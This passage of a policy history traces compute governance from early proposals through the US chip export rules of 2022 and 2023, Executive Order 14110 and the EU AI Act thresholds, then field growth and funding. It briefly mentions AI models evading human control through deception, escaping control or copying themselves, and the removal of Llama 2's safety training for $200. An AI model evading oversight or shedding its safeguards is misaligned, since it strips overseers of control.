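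The economic case depends on world demand for chips staying the same wherever factories are. If China builds fewer factories, companies elsewhere build more and buy the same machines, so equipment makers lose little in the long run. This seems plausible if the allies cooperate and China fails to build its own equipment industry. If either condition fails, equipment makers lose the Chinese market and China eventually gets its chips anyway.

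### Who has the chips, and for what

Khan thought the simplest and most powerful tool for controlling chips themselves was the foreign-produced direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 the United States had applied an expanded version to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC complied. No advanced chip factory could run without American equipment, so the rule could in principle reach all of them. He still preferred agreement with the countries where the factories were, because extraterritorial rules impose on allies and are hard to enforce.

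Khan noted that a Chinese organisation could get round any such rule by setting up a shell company in the United States and renting computing power from an American cloud provider. No chip would cross a border, so export controls would not apply. He suggested that cloud companies should check the identity and plans of customers whose purchases exceeded a large threshold, and that some of those customers should need a licence. He left open which law could require this.

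A one-page box in the same paper comes closest to the concerns of Dafoe and Brundage. In it, Khan proposed that sellers of advanced AI chips report the buyers, types and quantities whenever the chips went to or moved within "countries of concern". Governments could then restrict actors who were developing AI unsafely in ways that might set off a race to the bottom, or who were building military systems. This was already compute governance in nearly the modern sense, although it counted chips instead of the operations in a training run, which later thresholds used, and it targeted only certain foreign countries. A sales register also wouldn't show what the chips were computing, so governments would have needed another way to learn about unsafe work.

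Brundage had run into the same difficulty in 2017, when he imagined developers accepting safety monitoring in return for computing power. In April 2020 Brundage, by then at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their own work. Three of its ten recommendations were about hardware.

The most technical recommendation from Brundage and his co-authors was to develop security features for AI chips. Some ordinary processors already had secure enclaves, protected areas that keep code and data hidden from the rest of the machine and can produce cryptographic evidence of which program ran. Specialised AI chips generally lacked them. With one, a company could show an auditor, without handing over the data, that it had run a particular program. Brundage and his co-authors also asked one or more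 AI laboratories to measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project, and to report whether others could do the same. They wanted governments to pay for much more computing power for academics, who otherwise couldn't test what companies said about large systems.

These tools were mostly for developers willing to prove something about themselves, whereas Khan's proposals would work on people who did not want to cooperate. A secure enclave can show that a computation took place as described, but not that the developer isn't running another on other machines. An international agreement would also need a way to account for all the relevant chips.

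In 2022, the UK government began a review of the country's computing needs. A group of AI governance experts submitted evidence, titled *Future of compute review*, in which they recommended both more computing power for academics and a "tiered" system close to the idea of a compute threshold. The government would link its monitoring and oversight of AI development to the amount of compute used.

### Heim's list of open questions

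By 2021 there was enough of this work for *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021), a four-part series of forum posts, to present compute governance as a subfield of AI governance. Heim had trained as an electrical engineer and spent about 300 hours on the series for a Stanford research programme, with a CSET researcher as one of his two mentors. He was later a lead author on Sastry and colleagues' paper.

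Heim gave three reasons why compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data: it takes up physical space, it needs a lot of energy and water, and few companies supply it. He credited these reasons to an earlier list of research ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier. He also reported, from conversations with people in the field, that they agreed more about the goal of compute governance than about goals elsewhere in AI governance. They wanted to restrict less cautious actors' access to compute, but had no consensus on specific policies. In a footnote, the year before the US export rule, he called it "somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly within the next decades, and might even legally classify it as weapons.

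Heim wrote in the series that there was little published research on trends in compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and that more work could quickly improve understanding. He blamed missing data, since developers rarely published how much compute they had used. He did not say the same about the supply chain, where he thought CSET was already doing most of the research. If extra work is worth less the more people are already doing it, a newcomer in 2021 would have added more by measuring training runs than by writing another paper on lithography. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argued in *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that writers on competition law and regulation had paid too little attention to compute.

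Heim ended with a list of questions, which he said was nothing close to a research agenda. He had jotted them down while reading, so they show what one careful newcomer could not find answered. Heim marked these as more important:

- How much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending and how much from better hardware? Spending has to level off at some point, so growth that comes from hardware could last longer.
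- Which new kinds of computing, such as optical chips or chips stacked in three dimensions, should researchers monitor?
- Which measurements say most about how well hardware performs?
- Can AI systems help to design better AI chips and so speed up their own development?

The questions closest to policy carry no such mark:

- How could control of hardware limit access to harmful AI systems? Could someone switch chips off remotely, or build in a way for them to destroy themselves?
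- Could attackers use security flaws in chips to take over other people's computing power or make it unusable?
- Can developers split a training run across several data centres, and how fast must the connections be?
- Should regulators concentrate on particular companies, such as TSMC or Nvidia?
- Could limits on chip manufacturing slow AI progress, and what will American and European efforts to build up their own chip industries change?
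- If someone stole the blueprints for an important new computing technology, could they simply build it?
- Which AI systems belong in a dataset of training compute, and do public rankings of supercomputers reveal who has the compute?
- How fast are algorithms reducing the compute needed for a given result?

For governance questions more broadly, he referred readers to Anderljung and Carlier.

Heim partly answered his own question about measurement by noting that a chip's published speed is a peak that real work rarely reaches, because the processor often waits for data from memory or from other chips. Ten chips rated at 10 trillion operations per second each will usually deliver less than 100 trillion in practice. Nvidia's A100 chip doubled the performance of its predecessor, the V100, on the matrix calculations that AI relies on, but it also doubled the bandwidth between the chip and its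 memory and improved the links to other chips. Heim suspected that better connections could let existing hardware use much more of the processing power it already had. A regulator who lists chips by peak speed alone would miss that kind of improvement.

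## 2022–2024: governments adopt chip controls and compute thresholds

The United States was already withholding chips from Chinese computing centres when Brundage and Dafoe wrote about neglect. In February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security added four Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a register of buyers who may not be supplied with American goods without a licence. They were the National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, which housed the university's TianHe machines. The university had built the machines with American processors, and American officials believed China used them for work on nuclear explosives. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau's chip rule of 7 October, refers to the 2015 listings.

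Congress strengthened the agency three years later with the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, two weeks before Dafoe published his agenda. The act remains the legal basis for most of what BIS does. It allows BIS to impose a control without first publishing a draft for comment. The act's section on emerging technologies does require a comment period, but BIS chose not to use that section for chipmaking equipment in 2022 because it considered the matter urgent.

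BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, after American prosecutors charged the company with violating sanctions on Iran. Huawei could still buy many chips made abroad until BIS expanded the direct product rule in 2020. Even then, the agency considered license applications for telecoms equipment below 5G case by case, which suggests it was worried mainly about telephone networks.

Other listings were more closely related to AI. In June 2019 BIS listed five organisations that were building supercomputers and had ties to the military. In October it added police bureaus in Xinjiang and several companies, including the facial-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, over the surveillance and detention of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. In April 2021 it added seven more organisations, including the chip designer Phytium. The stated reasons for all these measures were weapons, sanctions,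 military modernisation and repression. AI was relevant as a surveillance tool, and none of the listings was based on a fear that developers might lose control of an AI system.

Each of these measures applied to a named buyer, so it worked only if officials and exporters could tell who the buyer was and what it wanted the chips for. China was pursuing "military-civil fusion", a policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. BIS came to argue that this policy made harmless customers too hard to identify, and in 2022 it began to restrict exports of the most capable chips to the whole country.

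Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had signalled the change in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that this was no longer enough. The law firm Covington's client note *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) connects the speech with the October rules and calls them a new approach to "technology containment".

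### The rule of 7 October 2022

The rule covered a chip that met two conditions at once:

- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions and leaving out ordinary working memory.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles.

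A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The score multiplies speed by bit length because chips usually work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a limit on raw speed would depend heavily on which format the seller quoted.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore barely met both conditions, and BIS very probably set the thresholds with that chip in mind. The test also fits Heim's observation that connections between chips matter as well as peak speed. Large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a gaming card with a fast processor but slow links is a poor substitute. The rule did not cover such cards.

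Sellers needed a licence to send covered chips to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. The direct product rule extended this to chips made abroad. BIS also restricted parts for any Chinese supercomputer that could perform 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them because of the chip controls.

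For chipmaking, the rule set its limits by what a Chinese factory produced. They covered:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional design that the industry adopted at about that size
- flash memory, which keeps data without power, with 128 or more layers
- working memory at 18 nm or below

Anyone who knew that a factory made such chips needed a licence to send it any item under BIS's jurisdiction, however ordinary. A new entry on the control list also covered certain machines that deposit thin layers of metal on a chip, regardless of which Chinese factory they were going to. BIS adopted roughly the 16 nm cut-off that Khan had considered but, against Khan's advice, acted before the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to match its controls.

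BIS also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping such a factory, even with foreign goods that the export rules did not otherwise cover, for example by servicing a Japanese machine. The 2018 act allows such controls for activities connected with nuclear weapons, missiles and a few similar dangers. BIS justified the restriction by saying that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, even when the Americans helping the factory could not tell what the chips were for.

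According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the restrictions on chipmaking items took effect immediately, those on people five days later, and those on advanced chips on 21 October. The agency later defended the quick timing, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and machines.

The declared aims throughout were national security and human rights. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said its armed forces could use advanced computing to make faster decisions, run autonomous weapons, jam radar, and model nuclear explosions and missile flights. It also cited the use of AI to track citizens. Brundage and Dafoe had worried about such deliberate uses by a rival state, but also about accidents and about developers who skimp on safety to win a race. The bureau gave neither of these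 last two concerns as a reason for the rule.

### Objections, and the change of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put the rule into effect before inviting comments. It received 43 sets of comments and answered them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

One commenter said that China's military systems mostly ran on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design needed advanced chips. Another commenter said the controls had significantly helped Chinese suppliers of materials. BIS admitted that Chinese firms might fill the gaps, but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China did not make. That answer holds only while China cannot make them, and Khan had expected Chinese buyers cut off from foreign chips to buy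 domestic ones. In response to the complaint that the controls were harming ordinary trade, BIS again cited military-civil fusion. This was also, in effect, its answer to Khan and Flynn's proposal to keep selling to peaceful commercial buyers.

Only one of the comments that BIS summarised closely resembled an argument for AI governance. The commenter thought that monitoring the production of supercomputers and AI would benefit the whole world, because unmonitored systems might fall into the wrong hands. BIS replied only that it agreed.

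The 2022 rule had a more serious technical flaw. It covered only chips that met both its processing speed and transfer rate conditions, and slowing a chip's links is much easier than designing a new processor. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing speed unchanged. The H800, a version of the faster H100, followed. BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the rule with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, though it did not name these products.

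In October 2023 it dropped the transfer rate altogether. (One of its replies to commenters still says that the limit remains, but the binding text omits it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the accompanying press statement, confirms the removal.) The new rule has two measures:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

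performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Total processing performance is therefore essentially the old score with a clearer definition. The area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors. For data-centre chips, the two measures combine as follows.

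| Total processing performance | Licence needed | Advance notice to BIS needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | at any density | – |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | density of 5.92 or more | density from 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | density of 5.92 or more | density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| Below 1,600 | no | no |

A seller who gives notice of a sale to China must wait up to 25 days while officials decide whether to allow it or require a licence. Consumer chips are exempt if their total processing performance is below 4,800, and otherwise need only the notice.

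Without a density limit, a company could avoid the limit on total performance by cutting a powerful chip into several small ones and selling more of them. A chip that scores 4,800 on 800 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6. Cutting it into three gives chips that each score 1,600 on 267 square millimetres, so their density is still 6 and each needs a licence. To avoid both the licence and the notice at a score of 1,600, a designer has to spread the circuits over more than 500 square millimetres. Three of those chips match the original but use almost twice as much silicon, which makes them expensive.

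The workaround still works for chips that score below 1,600, whatever their density. A buyer would need many more of them, and connecting so many would probably waste much of their speed. The A100 seems to have been the reference point again, since its density of about 6.0 is just above the limit of 5.92.

When BIS dropped the transfer rate from the rule, it stopped sellers from escaping the controls by slowing a chip's links, but left them free to compensate for a slower processor with faster links. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, scored just under 2,400 at a density of about 2.9, so it needed neither a licence nor advance notice under the new limits. Yet it could exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, 50% faster than the original A100.

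The revision also reached beyond China. Sellers now needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters in a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Sales to a further group of countries needed one too, though BIS would usually grant it, so that officials could see where chips went. BIS asked for comments on companies that rent out computing power but did not yet regulate them. (Later rules went further on both diversion and rental.)

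In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still gave national security as the aim of its chip controls, but its vocabulary had moved closer to that of AI governance researchers. In 2022 it had written mainly about supercomputers and AI applications. In 2023 it was concerned with "large dual-use AI foundation models", meaning big general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses, and with chips that could train "frontier" models. It still warned that China would use these models to design better weapons and fight more effectively.

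### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than two weeks after BIS released the revised rule. The order required American developers to give the government information, instead of restricting what they could buy. Sastry and colleagues point out that until then, the government usually learned about a powerful new model when its developer announced it to the public. Companies now had to report large training runs while still planning them, explain how they protected the models, and share test results, including those from tests in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

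Three figures determined who had to report:

- more than 10^26 operations to train a model
- more than 10^23 operations if the model learned mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins
- a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second

These figures were provisional and applied until the Commerce Department set its own. The order does not explain how they were chosen. According to Sastry and colleagues, the 10^26 figure was meant to capture future models, and no publicly known model had reached it by February 2024. One model did appear to exceed the figure for biological models. The thousandfold difference makes sense if a specialised model can help somebody make a pathogen with far less compute than a general one needs, but this is an inference.

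The cluster figure is easier to picture as a number of chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of the time, performs close to 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold, and these would draw about 128 megawatts before cooling. It would need roughly 330,000 of the older A100s, which each perform about 300 trillion operations per second. Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100s would have reached a fifth of the threshold.

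A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical peak, would complete a reportable training run in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training achieves perhaps 40% of peak performance, so the run would take about 29 days. The two thresholds therefore fit together reasonably well, since the order covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month. Smaller clusters could also train one, but more slowly. Amazon's would have needed nearly five months. The company training the model would have had to report the run, but nobody would have had to report the cluster.

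The drafters counted operations without regard to bit length, which BIS had included in its chip score. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 of them could reach 10^20 if the owner counted 8-bit operations. The training total has the same problem, because an operation on short numbers counts as much as one on long numbers.

The order also included a version of Khan's 2021 proposal for checks by cloud companies. American providers were to report foreign customers who used their machines for very large training runs.

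Its declared aims were both national security and AI safety. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. But the order also defined the models it was concerned with by three kinds of danger: making it easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last of these is a central worry of AI safety researchers, and it had no counterpart in the chip rules. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

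### The European Union's threshold

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no compute threshold. It sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, which does not suit a model with thousands of possible uses. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, and the political agreement of December 2023 included a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The act became law in 2024, and the rules for these models began to apply in August 2025.

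Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes with the most capable models and could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

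The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than a set threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it does not. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering other evidence, including its performance on tests, the size of its training data and how many businesses use it. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

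The Commission explained the choice of 10^25 FLOP in a Q&A published alongside the law. It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, which it identified as OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It considered extra duties for developers of models above that level reasonable because nobody yet understood those models' abilities well enough. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The legislators had therefore set the threshold just below the most advanced models, without evidence that danger begins at 10^25 rather than at half or twice that amount.

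The American threshold was ten times the EU's and above the training compute of every model then known. According to data presented by Sastry and colleagues, training compute for notable models had been doubling about every six months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in about 20 months. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, fell between the two thresholds at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The table gives the time that three clusters would need to reach each threshold at 40% of their peak speed.

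| Cluster | 10^23 (US, biological data) | 10^25 (EU) | 10^26 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A100s | 10 days | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 145 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

A well-funded university laboratory could plausibly have rented the first cluster for ten days, whereas only a few companies could have assembled the third.

Safety was a declared aim of the European law, along with fundamental rights and a single market for trustworthy AI. Its preamble lists possible systemic risks, including models that escape human control, copy themselves or help with chemical and biological weapons. National security was not an aim. The EU treaties leave it to member states, and the act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

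## 2022–2026: how many people and how much money the field gained

The field grew quickly after 2022, but some of the apparent growth comes from a broader definition of who belongs to it. The early counts left out officials. By 2025, the largest entry in one list of organisations working on AI governance was the European AI Office, the regulator that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

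### Headcounts

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of 500 people worked full time on non-technical AI safety, which includes governance, policy research, forecasting and advocacy, up from his estimate of 100 for 2022. Technical AI safety grew from about 300 to 600 over the same three years, so the policy side was now growing faster, though it had lagged in Farquhar's figures for 2016.

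The best evidence for the years just before that is Wiblin's recollection in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said that "a couple of years ago" there were dozens of people at best who were concerned about AI governance from a longer-term point of view.

| Date | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| about 2021 | AI governance with a long-term view (Wiblin's recollection) | dozens at best |
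| 2022 | Non-technical AI safety, full-time equivalents | 100 |
| 2022 | Researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar | 45 |
| September 2025 | Non-technical AI safety, full-time equivalents | 500 |
| September 2025 | Researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar | over 300 |

The fivefold rise is probably an overestimate. It implies growth of about 70% a year, whereas the curves that McAleese fitted to his data from 2010 to 2025 rise by roughly 30% a year. His table lists 45 organisations with 489 workers, slightly fewer than his headline total, and gives each one a founding year and a single staff figure. The 25 organisations that already existed at the end of 2022 had 294 workers in 2025, and the 20 newer ones had 195. If the older organisations had not grown, the field would have had 294 people in 2022 and grown by only two-thirds. The true figure presumably lies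 between that and fivefold. At 30% a year, 500 people in September 2025 would become about 650 a year later, but nobody has done a count for that date.

Some of the growth came from public bodies. McAleese's table lists 50 people at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together more than a sixth of the total. The figures for Dafoe's old group, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), come closest to a like-for-like comparison with the early claims. GovAI had "almost a dozen" people when he spoke to Wiblin and has 40 in the table. By the 1/N rule, one newcomer would have enlarged the group by 8% then and would enlarge it by 2.5% now.

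McAleese found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, then visited their websites and guessed what share of each staff worked on AI safety. Some readers of the post thought the counts were too high, and others thought they were too low. One who worked at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very capable AI. Another, from a technical research centre at Berkeley, said that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and misses many others who do the same work. The non-technical table also leaves out the RAND Corporation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the policy staff of Anthropic. The Google Scholar figures don't depend on a choice of organisations, but researchers pick their own tags, so some of the increase may come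 from people relabelling work they already did.

### Why compute governance has no headcount of its own

McAleese sorts organisations under headings such as research, governance and advocacy, but has no heading for compute, and one would be difficult to add. Heim was one of several researchers at GovAI when he spoke to Wiblin. Epoch AI, with 20 people in the non-technical table and 5 more in the technical one, measures training compute, but mainly to forecast AI progress. The paper by Sastry and colleagues had nineteen authors from fifteen institutions, including an economist and several machine-learning researchers who spent most of their time on other things. Counting all nineteen would overstate the full-time effort behind the paper, but leaving out the non-specialists would miss much of the expertise.

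Counts based on publications or institute websites also miss people who go into government, just when they start to affect policy. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that when he first became interested in compute, he "really saw nobody working on this" and assumed he must be wrong about its importance. This can't be literally true, since in 2021 he credited CSET with most of the research on the chip supply chain. He probably meant that nobody was treating compute as a general tool of AI governance. He later learned that others had looked into it and had either got stuck or gone into government, where they stopped communicating with the outside world.

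Wiblin added that the groundwork for the export controls had probably begun in government years before 2022. If so, many more people were already thinking about chips and AI than were in the AI governance community. He still thought officials rarely had time to look five or ten years ahead, so longer-range questions could be neglected even while many people worked on current ones.

No survey has established what share of McAleese's 500 people worked mainly on compute. If it were one in ten, there would be 50 specialists, and one more would add 2% to their number. If it were one in twenty, there would be 25, and one more would add 4%.

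Heim was more specific about which people were missing. He wanted engineers who understood AI chips, data centres or chip manufacturing and were willing to learn policy, and said that think tanks, governments and AI companies' governance teams all lacked them. The field could grow several times over without filling this gap. There had also been few places for such people to work. Heim found himself too technical for specialists in international relations and too political for engineers, and considered himself lucky to have found an institute that would pay for this work.

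### Money

Funders usually record AI safety spending separately from other causes, but they seldom separate governance from technical research. 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million.

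These two funders therefore gave about $76 million in 2023. Estimates for the entire field in 2017, based on Farquhar's work, are about $9 million to $10.5 million, so the two gave seven to eight times as much. The 2017 estimates included spending on researchers at AI companies, which the $76 million does not. A rough estimate for the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, adds $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. Annual totals also vary because funders record a multi-year grant in the year they make it. Open Philanthropy's 2021 total, for example, includes $11 million that a Berkeley research centre would spend over five years.

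Once governments took an interest, they could easily outspend the philanthropists. In April 2023 the UK announced £100 million for a single taskforce on large AI models, more than the two funders gave that year.

The total for compute governance depends even more on the definition. Sastry and colleagues count public investment in chip production as an existing form of compute governance, and report that the United States and the EU had each provided about $50 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. Each sum is more than 600 times the philanthropic total for 2023. But most of the subsidies served industrial and security aims, and funding a chip factory has little in common with funding research on chip registries. Anyone who calls compute governance underfunded has to exclude the subsidies, and should then also exclude their effects when judging what the field has achieved.

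### What the field thought it could do

Sastry and colleagues reviewed compute governance in February 2024. Besides measures that governments had already adopted, they described twelve mechanisms, grouped by whether they would make AI development more visible to governments, change who gets compute, or enforce rules. They did not recommend all twelve, and they disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable. The table lists some of the twelve, along with measures already in use.

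| Mechanism | State in February 2024 | Obstacle or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | In force | Buyers gain a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American technology |
| Reports on large training runs | Required in the United States | The collected reports would attract spies |
| Public computing power for academics | Under way | Credits for commercial cloud services strengthen the largest providers |
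| International register of AI chips | Open engineering question | Each chip needs a cheap identifier that does not damage it |
| Monitoring what chips compute | Needs research | Careless methods would expose private and commercial data |
| Government reserve of chips | Outline only | Chips lose value in storage, and the reserve's managers gain great power |
| Limits or off switches built into chips | "Highly speculative" | Attackers could take control of an off switch |

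Some of the ideas, such as the reserve, went far beyond existing policy. One or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them at a chosen pace. In one example, the reserve's managers would review the evidence every six months. If AI was advancing too quickly for society to adapt, they might fill only half of buyers' recent orders and hold the remaining chips for at least another six months. Meanwhile, they could rent out the stored chips for harmless work to recover some of the cost. The proposal acknowledged that society rarely trusts officials with the power to set the pace of an entire technical field, and left open whether it should do so here.

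The field had gained people faster than it had tested its tools. In 2020, Brundage and his co-authors had proposed measuring one project's compute in detail, and Sastry and colleagues still listed this among the pilot studies the field might need. They compared it with the joint experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union showed that seismic instruments could detect nuclear tests. Some questions Heim had noted in 2021 were also still open, such as how far developers could split a training run across several data centres.

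Although they supported compute governance, they warned that governments could use it to infringe civil liberties, protect powerful companies and entrench authoritarian regimes. It would also miss some dangers entirely. For example, no rule about large data centres would have caught the researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, using a single graphics processor and $200.

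The authors therefore proposed restrictions on compute governance itself:

- It should leave out consumer hardware and small-scale computing.
- Methods of oversight should reveal as little private information as possible.
- Controls on compute should apply only to harms so large that fines or compensation afterwards would not be enough.
- Regulators should review their lists and thresholds at least once a year.
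- Laws should provide safeguards such as judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

They argued that ordinary users had little to fear because renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. But the calculation in their footnote is for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, their figure for GPT-4. Under the same assumptions (an H100 at 30% of its peak speed, for $5.60 an hour), 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, which makes their argument stronger.

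### Did compute get too much attention?

Heim himself thought some officials were too keen on hardware. He told Wiblin and Harris that policymakers "just always love hardware" and that he had to explain how insecure most of it was. Wiblin questioned how long the approach could last, because he expected that within five or ten years, better training methods would let too many people train what were then the largest models. Heim replied that the leading developers would benefit from the same improvements and stay ahead, so governments could use the best models to defend against weaker ones. He saw compute governance as a way to gain time. That is a reason to work on it early and to avoid training a whole generation of specialists only in compute governance.

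The most substantial contrary evidence came from CSET, which had done much to direct attention to chips. CSET asked AI researchers whether lack of compute was what held them back, as many policymakers assumed. It published the results in April 2023 in *The Main Resource is the Human*, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) described the method more fully in *Resource Democratization*.

CSET compiled a list of 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at an American institution, and added 3,894 people in technical AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn. The survey took place mostly in June 2022 and drew 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together equal to less than 2% of the names on the two lists. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government. CSET published the questionnaire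 and analysis code in *Compute Survey 2022*, but ethics rules prevented the release of individual answers.

Of the respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant project. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute.

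They also expected compute to matter less in future. While 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. The share who strongly agreed about better algorithms was 31% for the past decade and 53% for the next.

Academics and industry researchers reported using similar amounts of compute, measured in graphics-processor hours. As Gelles and colleagues acknowledge, that measure counts an hour on an old, cheap chip the same as an hour on the latest one, so it could hide a large gap. Academics were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

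CSET concluded that compute is not an all-purpose way to promote AI progress. It also found that giving researchers more compute could widen inequalities, because those who already used the most also wanted more. Musser, the lead author of the 2023 report, argued in an opinion piece for *The Hill* that policy should suit the AI field as a whole and "not just … a few important but anomalous language models".

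This is a good argument about subsidies, because a university group without engineers will get little from a large allocation of chips. It is much weaker against compute thresholds, which are meant to find exactly those few anomalous models. Heavy users of compute were the exception in CSET's results. They worried more about getting enough, and they are the group closest to the developers whom the thresholds cover. The survey also took place about five months before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer researchers depended on very large models.

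If most AI research needs modest amounts of compute, export controls that deny a country the best chips will slow work on its largest models but leave much of its other research unaffected. CSET held a public event on 25 May, *How important is compute to the future of AI*, about what the research implied for export controls and public computing power. Hwang, who had complained in a 2018 paper that people ignored hardware, moderated the questions.

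Sastry and colleagues accepted part of the criticism, citing CSET's survey for the point that extra compute is useful only to people with the skills to use it. But they also wrote that the compute gap was one reason many professors had moved to industry, whereas most academics in the survey did not name compute as a major factor that might make them leave. Both can be true, since CSET surveyed many academics who had stayed, and those who cared most about compute may already have left.

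### Dependence on a few donors

Because so much of the money came from two funders, critics also asked whose views the field represented. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told the paper that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also feared that licences for advanced AI would protect the leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon said that fellows work for the offices that host them and that donors do not direct their work.

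Two months later, Politico reported that RAND, by then led by Matheny, CSET's founding director, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110. This is more direct evidence of influence than the placement of fellows, because it connects a donor's grantee to a specific government measure. It doesn't show that the donor chose the requirements, or that officials would have written different ones without RAND's help.

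Sastry and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, also acknowledged that requiring a licence to use large amounts of compute could create barriers to competition and allow companies to capture their regulator. Such barriers might have protected OpenAI.

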